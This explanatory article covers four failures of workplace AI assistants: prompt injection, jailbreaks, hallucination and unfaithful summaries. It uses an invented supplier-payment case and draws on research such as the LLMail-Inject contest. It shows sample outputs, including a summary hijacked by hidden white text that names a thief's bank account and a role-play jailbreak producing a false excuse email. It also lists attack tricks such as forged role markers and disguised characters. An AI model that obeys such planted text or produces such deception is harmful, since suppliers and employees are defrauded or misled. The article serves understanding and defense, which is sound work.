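# Prompt injection, jailbreaks, hallucinations and inaccurate summaries in workplace AI communications

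## How workplace assistants handle messages and four ways they go wrong

A workplace assistant is an AI system that reads an organization's messages, meetings and files to summarize them or draft new ones. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this inside Outlook, Teams and Word, and Gemini does it inside Google Workspace. Other companies sell notetakers that join video meetings and send out minutes afterwards. These products run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting one word fragment after another. People use them to catch up on long email threads, find out what was decided in a meeting they missed, or draft replies.

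A workplace assistant's response can go wrong in four ways. Hidden text in a message can steer the assistant (prompt injection), or a user can persuade it to break its rules (a jailbreak). The assistant can also invent content (a hallucination) or misstate the material it was asked to summarize (an inaccurate summary). Knowing how the assistant produces an answer helps readers tell these apart.

### The path of one request

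Suppose an employee asks for a summary of an email thread and of yesterday's meeting about it. Emails and chat messages are already text, but speech has to be transcribed first. In Microsoft Teams, the meeting's organizer can choose whether Copilot works from a transcript that stays available afterwards or from speech-to-text data that disappear when the meeting ends. Errors can enter at this stage, before a model has summarized anything. Microsoft (2024) told users to make sure the transcript's language setting matched the language being spoken. It said on the same page that Copilot took the first part of an attendee's display name as the name to use, so a colleague whose surname came first could appear under an unexpected name.

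The assistant then searches for items relevant to the request, a step called retrieval. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists the places Copilot searches: the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches. Microsoft calls this step grounding. It says the search reaches only what the user already has permission to open, and Google says Gemini follows an organization's existing access controls. These permissions don't depend on who wrote an item, so an email from a stranger passes the check because it is in the user's own inbox.

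Limits on retrieval can also cause an assistant to leave things out. In 2024 Copilot could look back at most 30 days in a Teams chat, and Microsoft warned that answers might be limited for meetings longer than about two hours.

The software then joins everything into one context, which is all the text the model receives for one request. A diagram from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) shows the context for a financial chatbot. It contains a standing instruction from the developer (be helpful, be concise), the earlier questions and answers, the user's new question, and two company documents the system has just looked up. The model receives instructions and all other text through the same channel. Some of that text may be untrusted content, which comes from someone who has no authority to instruct the assistant, such as an outside sender.

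Copilot sends the context to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which write a reply, and then processes that reply further. Microsoft says this stage includes more lookups in the organization's data, classifiers for harmful content, and checks on security, compliance and privacy. When the text appears in the app, the user may just read it, paste it into an email, or file it. Teams offers to open answers of more than 1,300 characters in Word and tables in Excel. Some versions of Copilot can also act on their own output, for instance by operating a web browser, so a mistake in the text can lead to a wrong action.

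### A postponed payment

In this invented example, a company buys metal housings from a supplier, Halden Castings. Ivo Brandt of Halden writes: "Invoice 4471 for €48,000 falls due on 12 March. Please confirm the date of payment." Priya, who handles purchasing, passes this on to her colleagues and adds that 11 of the 200 housings failed a first inspection.

At the next day's meeting Marta, the head of finance, says, "Let's hold the Halden payment until 26 March so quality can finish checking the batch." Tomas, who runs production, objects. "If we pay late they may stop the April delivery," he says, "and we have no second supplier." Marta replies that she understands the risk but is still moving the date. She asks Priya to tell Halden the same day.

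Here is a correct summary, followed by four outputs that went wrong.

| Output | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| Correct summary | Marta moved the €48,000 Halden payment from 12 to 26 March so that quality can finish checking the batch. Tomas objected: Halden may stop the April delivery, and there is no second supplier. Priya will tell Halden today. |
| Prompt injection | Marta confirmed the €48,000 Halden payment for 12 March, to the new bank account in Ivo Brandt's email. Tomas asked about the April delivery. Priya will tell Halden today. |
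| Jailbreak | Dear Ivo, a fault in our bank's transfer system has delayed payment of invoice 4471. You will receive the €48,000 on 26 March. I apologize for the inconvenience. |
| Hallucination | Marta moved the €48,000 Halden payment from 12 to 26 March so that quality can finish checking the batch. Tomas objected: Halden may stop the April delivery, and there is no second supplier. Halden has accepted the new date and will charge no late fee. Priya will write to Halden today. |
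| Inaccurate summary | The team agreed to move the €48,000 Halden payment from 12 to 26 March so that quality can finish checking the batch. Priya will tell Halden today. |

### Who causes each failure

In a prompt injection, an outside party places instructions in untrusted content and the assistant follows them. In the example, a thief who had broken into Ivo's mailbox added white text on a white background to his email, instructing the assistant to report the payment as confirmed and to name a different bank account. Priya saw an ordinary email, but the assistant received the hidden instructions along with the rest of the text.

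The thief never used the company's assistant directly, which is typical of these attacks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes another case, in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV and a recruiter's AI tool treats it as an order to approve the applicant. The attacks can also do more than produce a false summary. NIST describes email assistants that forward private messages to an attacker, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, exposed confidential data to an outsider who only had to send an email.

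In a jailbreak, the user prompts the assistant to break rules that its maker or the employer has set. Suppose the company has configured its assistant never to give suppliers a false reason for late payment. Priya asks for one and the assistant refuses. She then presents her request as part of a role-play for a training course, gets the email about the bank's transfer system, and sends it to Ivo. Role-play is one of the standard techniques in NIST's catalogue. Priya knows the email is false, so a warning on her screen to check the output would not protect Ivo from being deceived.

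The other two failures are unintentional. A hallucination is a statement in the output that neither the source nor the facts support. The claim that Halden accepted the new date is an example, because nobody had told Halden about it. An inaccurate summary misleads readers about its source by adding, omitting or distorting information, attributing it to the wrong person or giving it the wrong emphasis. The summary in the last row of the table gets the amount, the dates and the reason right, but it leaves out the objection and presents a decision Marta made against Tomas's advice as one the team agreed on. If Halden does stop the April delivery, anyone who looks up this summary will conclude that no one foresaw it.

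These categories partly overlap. The sentence about the late fee is a hallucination, and because it appears in a summary, it also makes that summary inaccurate by addition. Faithfulness is a broader measure of how fully the source supports every statement in the output. A summary that correctly added Halden's street address from the web would contain no hallucination but would not be fully faithful to the thread. Microsoft uses the term "ungrounded content" for material that appears correct but is missing from the sources, which would cover both the true address and the invented waiver.

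A prompt injection often shows up as an inaccurate summary. NIST notes that researchers have used planted text to make systems produce "arbitrarily incorrect summaries" of their sources. A wrong payment date in a summary could therefore come from an attacker or from a model error, and an investigator would have to check the context to find out which.

### Different names for the same things

Writers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" inconsistently. "Prompt injection" dates from 2022, and many authors now also apply it to what users do themselves. NIST divides it into direct prompt injection, which comes from the user, and indirect prompt injection, which comes from a third party who controls something the system reads. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around limits on the output. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about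 defending AI agents, also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where a malicious user overrides the system's instructions.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks in applications built on language models, uses the widest definition of prompt injection. It counts any input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The software developer Willison (2024) had already complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking.

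Even within Microsoft, the terms vary. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) calls a user's attempt to override Copilot's instructions a "user prompt injection attack" and an attempt that arrives in an infected file a "cross-prompt injection attack". The log entry for the user's attempt, however, is labelled "JailbreakDetected". Microsoft's general description of Copilot uses the terms "direct jailbreak" and "indirect jailbreak" instead.

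The definition matters when reading statistics, because a count under the wide one combines employees who test the assistant's limits with outsiders who send poisoned email. The employee probably needs a talk with a manager, while the outsider's email calls for a technical defense. Below, prompt injection always means the indirect kind, which a third party plants, and jailbreak means something the user does.

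OWASP also groups unintended failures under the broad heading "misinformation", which covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a decision. OWASP reports that misinformation is among the top risks by number of recorded incidents, while prompt injection, which ranks first overall, would not make the top ten by that measure. OWASP suggests that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the incident counts cannot confirm it.

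### Why a false summary is hard to spot and travels far

The five texts about Halden all have an even tone and precise figures, so readers can't pick out the true one by its style. Microsoft warns of overreliance, in which users accept wrong or incomplete output, and says the main reason is that mistakes "may be hard to detect". Its remedies include links to sources where possible and a notice that AI-generated content may contain errors. The notice also appears beside correct summaries, so it doesn't help users identify the inaccurate ones.

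Source links help readers catch some of these errors more than others. A reader who doubts that Halden waived the late fee can look for the email that says so and find none. The link for the injected bank account leads to a message that really came from Ivo's mailbox, so it seems to support the claim. Tomas's objection is missing from the summary and has no link, so only someone who was in the meeting or rereads the transcript will notice the omission. Microsoft acknowledged in its 2024 guidance that meeting summaries "will not always cover 100% of the meeting content" and suggested asking follow-up questions, but a reader who has never heard of an objection has little reason to ask about one.

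A person who asks a chatbot a general-knowledge question usually reads the answer alone and can ask again. Workplace text gets passed on to other people. Marta's assistant might send the summary to an accounts clerk who was not at the meeting, has never seen the thread and may lack access to records of either. The clerk then decides whether to pay based on three sentences. Firms also produce a lot of this kind of text. In brokerage firms, for example, summarization is the most common use of generative AI.

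A summary may also remain after its source is gone. If the organizer has allowed Copilot "only during the meeting" and nobody starts a transcript, Microsoft makes both the speech data and the exchanges with Copilot unavailable once the meeting ends. A summary that somebody copied into a document is then the only written account, and no one can check it against what people said. Even with a transcript, repeating the request would not confirm whether the summary is accurate, because the model's wording varies slightly each time. Because assistants retrieve files, a false sentence in a filed summary can enter the context of a later request, where it looks like text from any other company document.

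### How to measure whether anyone catches the errors

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well human reviewers and automated detectors find such failures. Recall is the share of real failures they catch, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items they wrongly flag.

Suppose an office produces 200 summaries in a week, and 10 of them are wrong. A checking program flags 8 of those 10, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 19 of the 190 correct summaries, a false positive rate of 10%. An employee who checks every flagged summary reads 27 to find the 8 wrong ones, and the other 2 wrong summaries go out unflagged. Both figures are needed to judge the program, since one that flagged every summary would have perfect recall but leave the employee to check all 200.

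How often the failure occurs matters just as much. Emails that carry an injection are presumably much rarer than faulty summaries. If one email in 2,000 carries an injection, a filter with the same two rates will raise about 200 false alarms for each real attack and still miss one attack in five.

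## Theoretical explanations of the four failures

A language model has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from text that someone wants summarized, and prompt injection exploits this. The software converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the Halden example, the developer's standing instructions might come first, then the request for a summary, then Ivo Brandt's email with its hidden sentences. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and nothing in that calculation ensures that only the developer's tokens can act as instructions.

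David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with SQL injection, a much older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a query with blanks in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever it contains.

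Language models have no such blanks. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to distrust it, but David C argues that this imposes a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. This is an unproven forecast about current models. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

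The weakness became a danger to users once applications began to feed models text from outside sources. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could reach a user remotely by planting text where the user's model would retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

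### Training a model to rank its instructions

Chat models receive text with special tokens that mark each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web search. But these tokens are part of the same sequence as the rest of the text, and a model has to learn from examples how much weight to give them.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) set out to teach models to rank instructions by their source. They compared models without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their ranking puts the developer's messages at the top, the user's below them, and tool outputs at the bottom. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that serves the same aim as the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore one that conflicts with them, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

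In "The Instruction Hierarchy", Wallace et al. trained a model to handle compatible and conflicting instructions differently. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction.

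Wallace and colleagues set a stricter rule for summarizing: no instruction inside the text is legitimate, so the model should summarize the text whatever it contains. To get correct answers for training, they had a model do such tasks with an explicit warning not to obey the text. They used GPT-4 to remove the cases in which the model obeyed the planted instruction anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that the model would behave as if the warning were always there.

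The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted many more attacks, including types absent from its training. It also did far better than a model that was only given the ranking in its instructions. Wallace and colleagues still expected it to be vulnerable to powerful attacks. It could remain vulnerable because training only makes a model less likely to obey planted text, whereas a parameterised query rules that out. Ying and colleagues found that later models could often recognize an injection when asked about it directly but still acted on it while using tools.

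Training a model to rank messages by privilege also depends on those messages being labeled correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the markers of a more privileged message inside tool output, so the training works in the attacker's favor. Ordinary software can also mislabel text without an attacker. Wallace and colleagues noted that developers typically paste the text to be summarized into the same message as the instruction to summarize it, which erases the difference in rank. They advised putting the two in separate messages.

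Offices distinguish authority more finely than these rankings do. For example, Marta may change a payment date while Ivo may only request a change, but an assistant retrieves both their emails through the same tool. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe. The extra levels would help only if the software first identified who wrote each email and what that person is allowed to decide.

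Ying and colleagues instead enforce the boundary outside the model. In their AgentVisor system, a separate auditor reviews every tool call the assistant proposes. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. The auditor never reads the retrieved email, so text hidden there can't give it instructions directly. This could stop an assistant from forwarding Priya's inbox to a thief, but not from writing the false Halden summary, because writing a summary for the person who asked involves no further tool call to check.

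### What the impossibility argument proves

Some attacks contain no illicit instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the email is an attack depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that ignored all such claims would not be fooled by false ones, but it would also reject genuine approvals.

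One analysis of these cases uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker falsifies one of these details, for example by forging the sender or inventing a permission, so that the action would be appropriate if the false detail were true.

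The Halden payment illustrates their theorem. Suppose an email from Ivo's address gives a new bank account and says that Marta approved the change by phone. The assistant can enter the new account in the payment form or leave the form alone. Marta may have approved the change, or a thief may have written the email. If the assistant has exactly the same information in both cases, it must enter the account with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore pays the thief with probability p and blocks the genuine change with probability 1 − p. For example, an assistant that enters the account 20% of the time will fall for 20% of such attacks and block 80% of such genuine requests. Because the two error rates always add up to 1, no policy can get both below one half.

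The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of indistinguishable worlds exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they do not prove every deployment contains such a pair, and that a trusted check that distinguishes the two worlds removes the problem. They argue informally that the problem will persist because attackers can invent an open-ended range of stories and each check covers only some of them. In the Halden theft, for example, a check on the sender would pass an email from Ivo's real mailbox, but a phone call to Marta would distinguish the two worlds. The theorem therefore establishes a trade-off when information is missing, but not how often an assistant has to act without that information.

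The trade-off may also do little harm. A firm that requires a phone call before every change of bank details has chosen p = 0 for its assistant. This delays some genuine changes by an afternoon but avoids sending €48,000 to a thief.

The proof does not refer to language models, and an accounts clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. David C's argument concerns how models process text, so the two problems need separate remedies. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still accept a false claim about Marta's approval, and verifying approvals would not stop the assistant from following an instruction in white text to misreport a date.

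An assistant can usually avoid the trade-off in a summary by attributing each claim to its source. "Ivo's email gives a new account and says Marta approved it" is accurate whether or not she did. The assistant goes wrong when it drops the attribution and writes that the account has changed.

The paper's own experiments show models making this kind of mistake. In 96.7% of scenarios, an attacking model that kept rewriting its emails got an assistant to send a reply the user had not authorized. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user inside the attacker's email. When the attack was cruder, the same assistant had correctly described the permission as the sender's claim. Withholding the reply was always right under the experiment's rules, so these failures show how difficult the judgment is for current models without ruling out that a better model could make it.

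### Two mechanisms behind jailbreaks

Ranking text by its source helps less against a jailbreak than against prompt injection, because a jailbreak comes from the user, whom the assistant is supposed to obey in almost everything. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails in these cases.

One explanation for jailbreaks is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and decline certain requests. These goals rarely conflict, but a user can write a request that makes them conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a workplace assistant not to speculate about who will be promoted. An employee proposes a word game in which every legal move is a colleague's name, then asks for the next department head. The training to follow instructions and the training to continue text plausibly both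 favor giving a name, and only the training to decline favors refusing. Whether the assistant answers depends on which tendency is stronger for that wording. Priya's role-play in the Halden example worked in a similar way.

The other mechanism is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of languages, formats and styles than the examples that teach it to refuse. It may therefore be able to carry out a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The same assistant might decline a plain question about promotions but produce a seating plan for next year's management dinner that shows the likely new department head in that role's seat. Wei and colleagues' best-known example was a request written in a computer encoding that the model could decode but that its safety training had hardly covered.

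"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argues that larger models would not fix either cause of jailbreaks it identifies, which are conflicting training objectives and safety training that misses some of the formats a model understands. The conflict comes from how developers train a model, and a more capable model understands more formats in which it must learn to refuse. The evidence came from 2023 models. The two mechanisms also explain a jailbreak afterwards better than they predict which wording will work next, and many jailbreaks plausibly use both.

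Training on the instruction hierarchy applies directly to jailbreaks that target an employer's rules, because the employer usually writes those rules into the developer's message, which ranks above the user's. The model maker's own rules are mostly trained into the model. As Wallace and colleagues observed, a jailbreak against those rules often contradicts no earlier instruction in the context, so there is no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve.

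The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training data to see what would happen, and the model still became more resistant to them. It also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Similarly, if an employer widened the ban on promotion talk to cover every request that mentions colleagues and seniority, the ban would block the seating plan but probably also many ordinary organization charts.

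### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them then at OpenAI, give the most developed theory of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that a model that cannot reliably recognize false statements will also produce them, even if all its training data was true.

Take a fixed collection of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are false. The training data contain only valid ones, an assumption that favors the model. Now imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training data. The other half are false texts, picked evenly from the E possibilities. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

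error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. δ (delta) measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the 1/E line.

The proof counts false texts above and below that line. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model accepts one, it gives that text a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the text's share of the test. The false texts it accepts therefore contribute at least twice as much to its output as to its error rate on the test.

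The valid texts that the model wrongly rejects are the ones below the line. Valid texts make up half the test, so the rejected ones' share of the training text, m, is twice their share of the test. The model's own output below the line must also come to m, give or take δ. At most V/E of that output can be valid, because there are only V valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least m − V/E − δ, is false. Adding the falsehoods above the line to those below it gives the formula.

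A birthday example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in training and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are false. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the 1/364 threshold, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%.

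A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. One that always answered "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so δ would be large. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It pushes δ toward zero because if the model put too much or too little of its total probability above the line, shifting some across would improve its predictions.

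The theory also gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. After pretraining, a model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The number of facts seen once indicates how many the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not explain invented references, which have been among the most prominent hallucinations even though books and articles usually get many mentions. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

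This claim applies to models straight after pretraining, and it does not mean that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why guessing survives later training

Developers use a second stage of training to make models more truthful and useful, and this reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. A model that doesn't know the answer can therefore score only by guessing, so a model tuned for high scores should always guess. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

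"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score if and only if the model's confidence is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprinted this as 2.) A guess held with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, which scores zero.

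| Confidence in the guess | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also reduced the share of correct answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score. Without the remedy, all four models scored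 below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions included the penalty, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

These results support the claim about incentives, at least for short questions with one right answer, but they do not show how much hallucination would disappear if developers changed their tests. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can tell their good answers from their bad ones well enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers.

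Yona and colleagues simulate the tradeoff between avoiding errors and giving correct answers. Their simulated model answers wrongly 25% of the time. When one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model is more confident in the correct one 71% of the time, a level they consider typical of published results. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even if the 71% figure rose to 85%, near the top of the range they found, it would have to withhold about 28%. Users might not accept an assistant that stayed silent so often. Better grading could persuade developers to accept some of this loss, but it would not remove the tradeoff.

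They propose instead that a model keep giving uncertain answers but say that they are uncertain, and that the word "hallucination" be reserved for errors stated with confidence. "Halden has probably accepted the new date" would be less harmful than the flat statement in the invented summary. But nobody had told Halden about the date, so "probably" would still mislead, and a colleague passing the message on could easily drop the word.

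*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The newer theorem is more flexible because it lets the analyst decide which texts count as errors, but its result therefore depends on the analyst deciding sensibly.

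### Why summaries go wrong with the source in view

An assistant that summarizes a thread does not have to remember anything about Halden Castings, because the amount, the dates and the objection are all in the context. The rule about facts that appear once in training therefore does not apply to them. The model can also check a candidate sentence against the source, so it should misclassify fewer statements and, by the theorem, should make fewer errors than when it answers from memory.

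The theorem is also harder to apply to summaries. Its general version covers responses to a prompt, and the prompt can be a thread. But the bound subtracts the ratio of valid responses to false ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the subtraction hardly matters. A thread has countless acceptable summaries and countless bad ones, and if the ratio is not small, the bound may guarantee nothing. The theory also classifies every response as either valid or false, which fits poorly when a summary leaves out Tomas's objection but contains only true sentences.

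A model can misread a source even when the text is in front of it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters, which makes the letters harder to count. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right. Retrieval has a similar limit. If a search finds no reply from Halden, a model that has learned to give complete answers may still supply one, such as "Halden has accepted the new date", because sentences like that often follow a decision in meeting minutes.

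*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source, as when a summary says that Tomas moved the payment. An extrinsic error adds material that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as Halden's waiver of the late fee. Under this definition, an extrinsic addition can be true, like the supplier's street address taken from the web. Yona and colleagues use "extrinsic" more narrowly, for statements that are false about the world, so counts of extrinsic errors from different papers may not be comparable. A reader can correct an intrinsic error by checking the source, but needs other evidence to tell whether an extrinsic addition is true.

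Omissions fall outside this distinction, and every summary has them. The correct Halden summary is 38 words long. If an employee asks for 25, it is tempting to cut the sentence about Tomas, because the decision and Priya's task then fit into 24 words. A better editor would keep the warning by shortening the wording or dropping the amount. That requires judging what the reader will do with the summary, and the accounts clerk and the head of production need different things from it. A model that has learned from typical minutes may well favor decisions and tasks over dissent, though how strongly it does so would have to be measured. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, which covers the grading of medical summaries, counts something as omitted if a medical professional would have included it. This is a sensible standard, but the result depends on which professional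 is consulted.

Summaries can easily lose short words that carry uncertainty. Tomas said that Halden "may" stop the April delivery, and Priya reported that 11 housings had failed "a first inspection". If a summary leaves out those words, a reader would think that Halden is stopping the delivery and that 11 housings are defective. The shortened sentences read as well as the originals, so their style would not alert a reader to the error. Graders of medical summaries check for this error by asking whether a summary keeps the confidence and specificity of its source.

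*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models given long inputs used information best when it was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle. The paper tested models available in 2023, and the size of the effect varies between models. Where the effect persists, a summary of a long meeting is more likely to omit an objection raised halfway through than the same objection raised in the closing minutes.

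Transcription errors carry over into the summary. If the speech recognizer drops the "no" from Tomas's "we have no second supplier", a summary that reports a second supplier may be faithful to the transcript but wrong about the meeting. Checking the summary against the transcript would not reveal the mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transcript gets 98% of the important sentences right and the summarizer handles 95% of the sentences it receives correctly. If the errors are independent, about 93% of the important sentences come through both stages intact. Real errors are not fully independent. A capable model might infer from Tomas's worry about the April delivery that there is no second supplier, and restore the missing "no". The summary would then be right about the meeting but unfaithful to the transcript, which is the only record of it.

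## Experiments on prompt injection and jailbreaks

Researchers estimate the odds that an assistant will obey text planted in an email by attacking assistants and counting the successes. The test closest to everyday office use is a public contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues describe in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). They built a simulated assistant that could search a mailbox, summarize what it found and send email. Contestants emailed its imaginary user to try to make the assistant send a message the user had not requested. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct texts.

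### A contest to hijack an email assistant

The contest had four levels, which differed in what the user asked and in how the attacker's email reached the assistant.

| Level | The user's request | Emails in the context | The attacker's goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Summarize the two most recent emails | Two, with the attacker's second | Make the assistant send a set word to a set address |
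| 2 | Summarize the ten most recent emails | Ten, with the attacker's in the middle | The same |
| 3 | Answer a question about a named project | The ten most relevant, so the attacker's email had to rank among them | The same |
| 4 | Answer a question about the second-quarter budget | The ten most relevant | Make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the address |

Contestants knew how each defense worked, could try as often as they liked, and learned after every attempt which steps had succeeded. They could not see the assistant's replies, its standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool. A real thief writing to Priya would probably get less feedback, because companies don't usually tell outsiders which of their emails a filter stopped.

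Many of the top teams forged the markers that separate a user's message from other text. Some wrote fake conversations that seemed to continue the user's task, and others mixed languages or disguised characters. One successful email was a chatty note with no technical tricks, in which a supposed colleague needed a confirmation sent, complained that the boss was yelling, and promised pizza and beer in return.

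The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 371,000 attempts. In about 3,000 of them (fewer than 1%), the email reached the assistant, escaped detection and made it send the right content to the right address.

The detectors flagged roughly half of the emails that reached the assistant. About 12% of the flagged emails made the assistant write exactly the message the attacker wanted, compared with 1.7% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between disguising an attack and making it work. If the flagged emails had gone through, about 24,000 attempts would have succeeded instead of 3,000.

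The assistant ran on either Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft, or GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source. GPT-4o-mini was harder to attack. Surprisingly, it resisted best at Level 1, where the context held only two emails and the attack came last. At least for this model, summarizing a longer inbox was riskier.

### How the defenses compared

The researchers tested four defenses separately and then together. Spotlighting marks the text of incoming emails, for example by replacing every space with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The other three are detectors. A text classifier, Microsoft's own Prompt Shield, looks for wording typical of attacks. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, and raises an alarm if the model's task seems to have changed. An LLM judge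 is a second language model that reads the emails and flags injections.

After the contest, the researchers ran every detector on all the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The table shows each detector's recall and two measures of how well the defenses worked during the contest.

| Defense | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks | Average tries before a team's first success | Teams that beat it at Level 4 (GPT-4o-mini) |
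| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | not a detector | not a detector | not reported | 53% |
| TaskTracker (three versions) | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 159 | 44% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 | 32% |
| All together | 99.8% (detectors only) | not reported | not reported | 17% |

The text classifier did worst because real work email is full of instructions such as "Please send the confirmation today," whose wording doesn't show whether they are attacks. An LLM judge can check whom an instruction addresses and whether it fits the user's request, but it costs much more to run. At the settings used to measure recall, no detector flagged any of the researchers' harmless synthetic emails, though real inboxes are far more varied.

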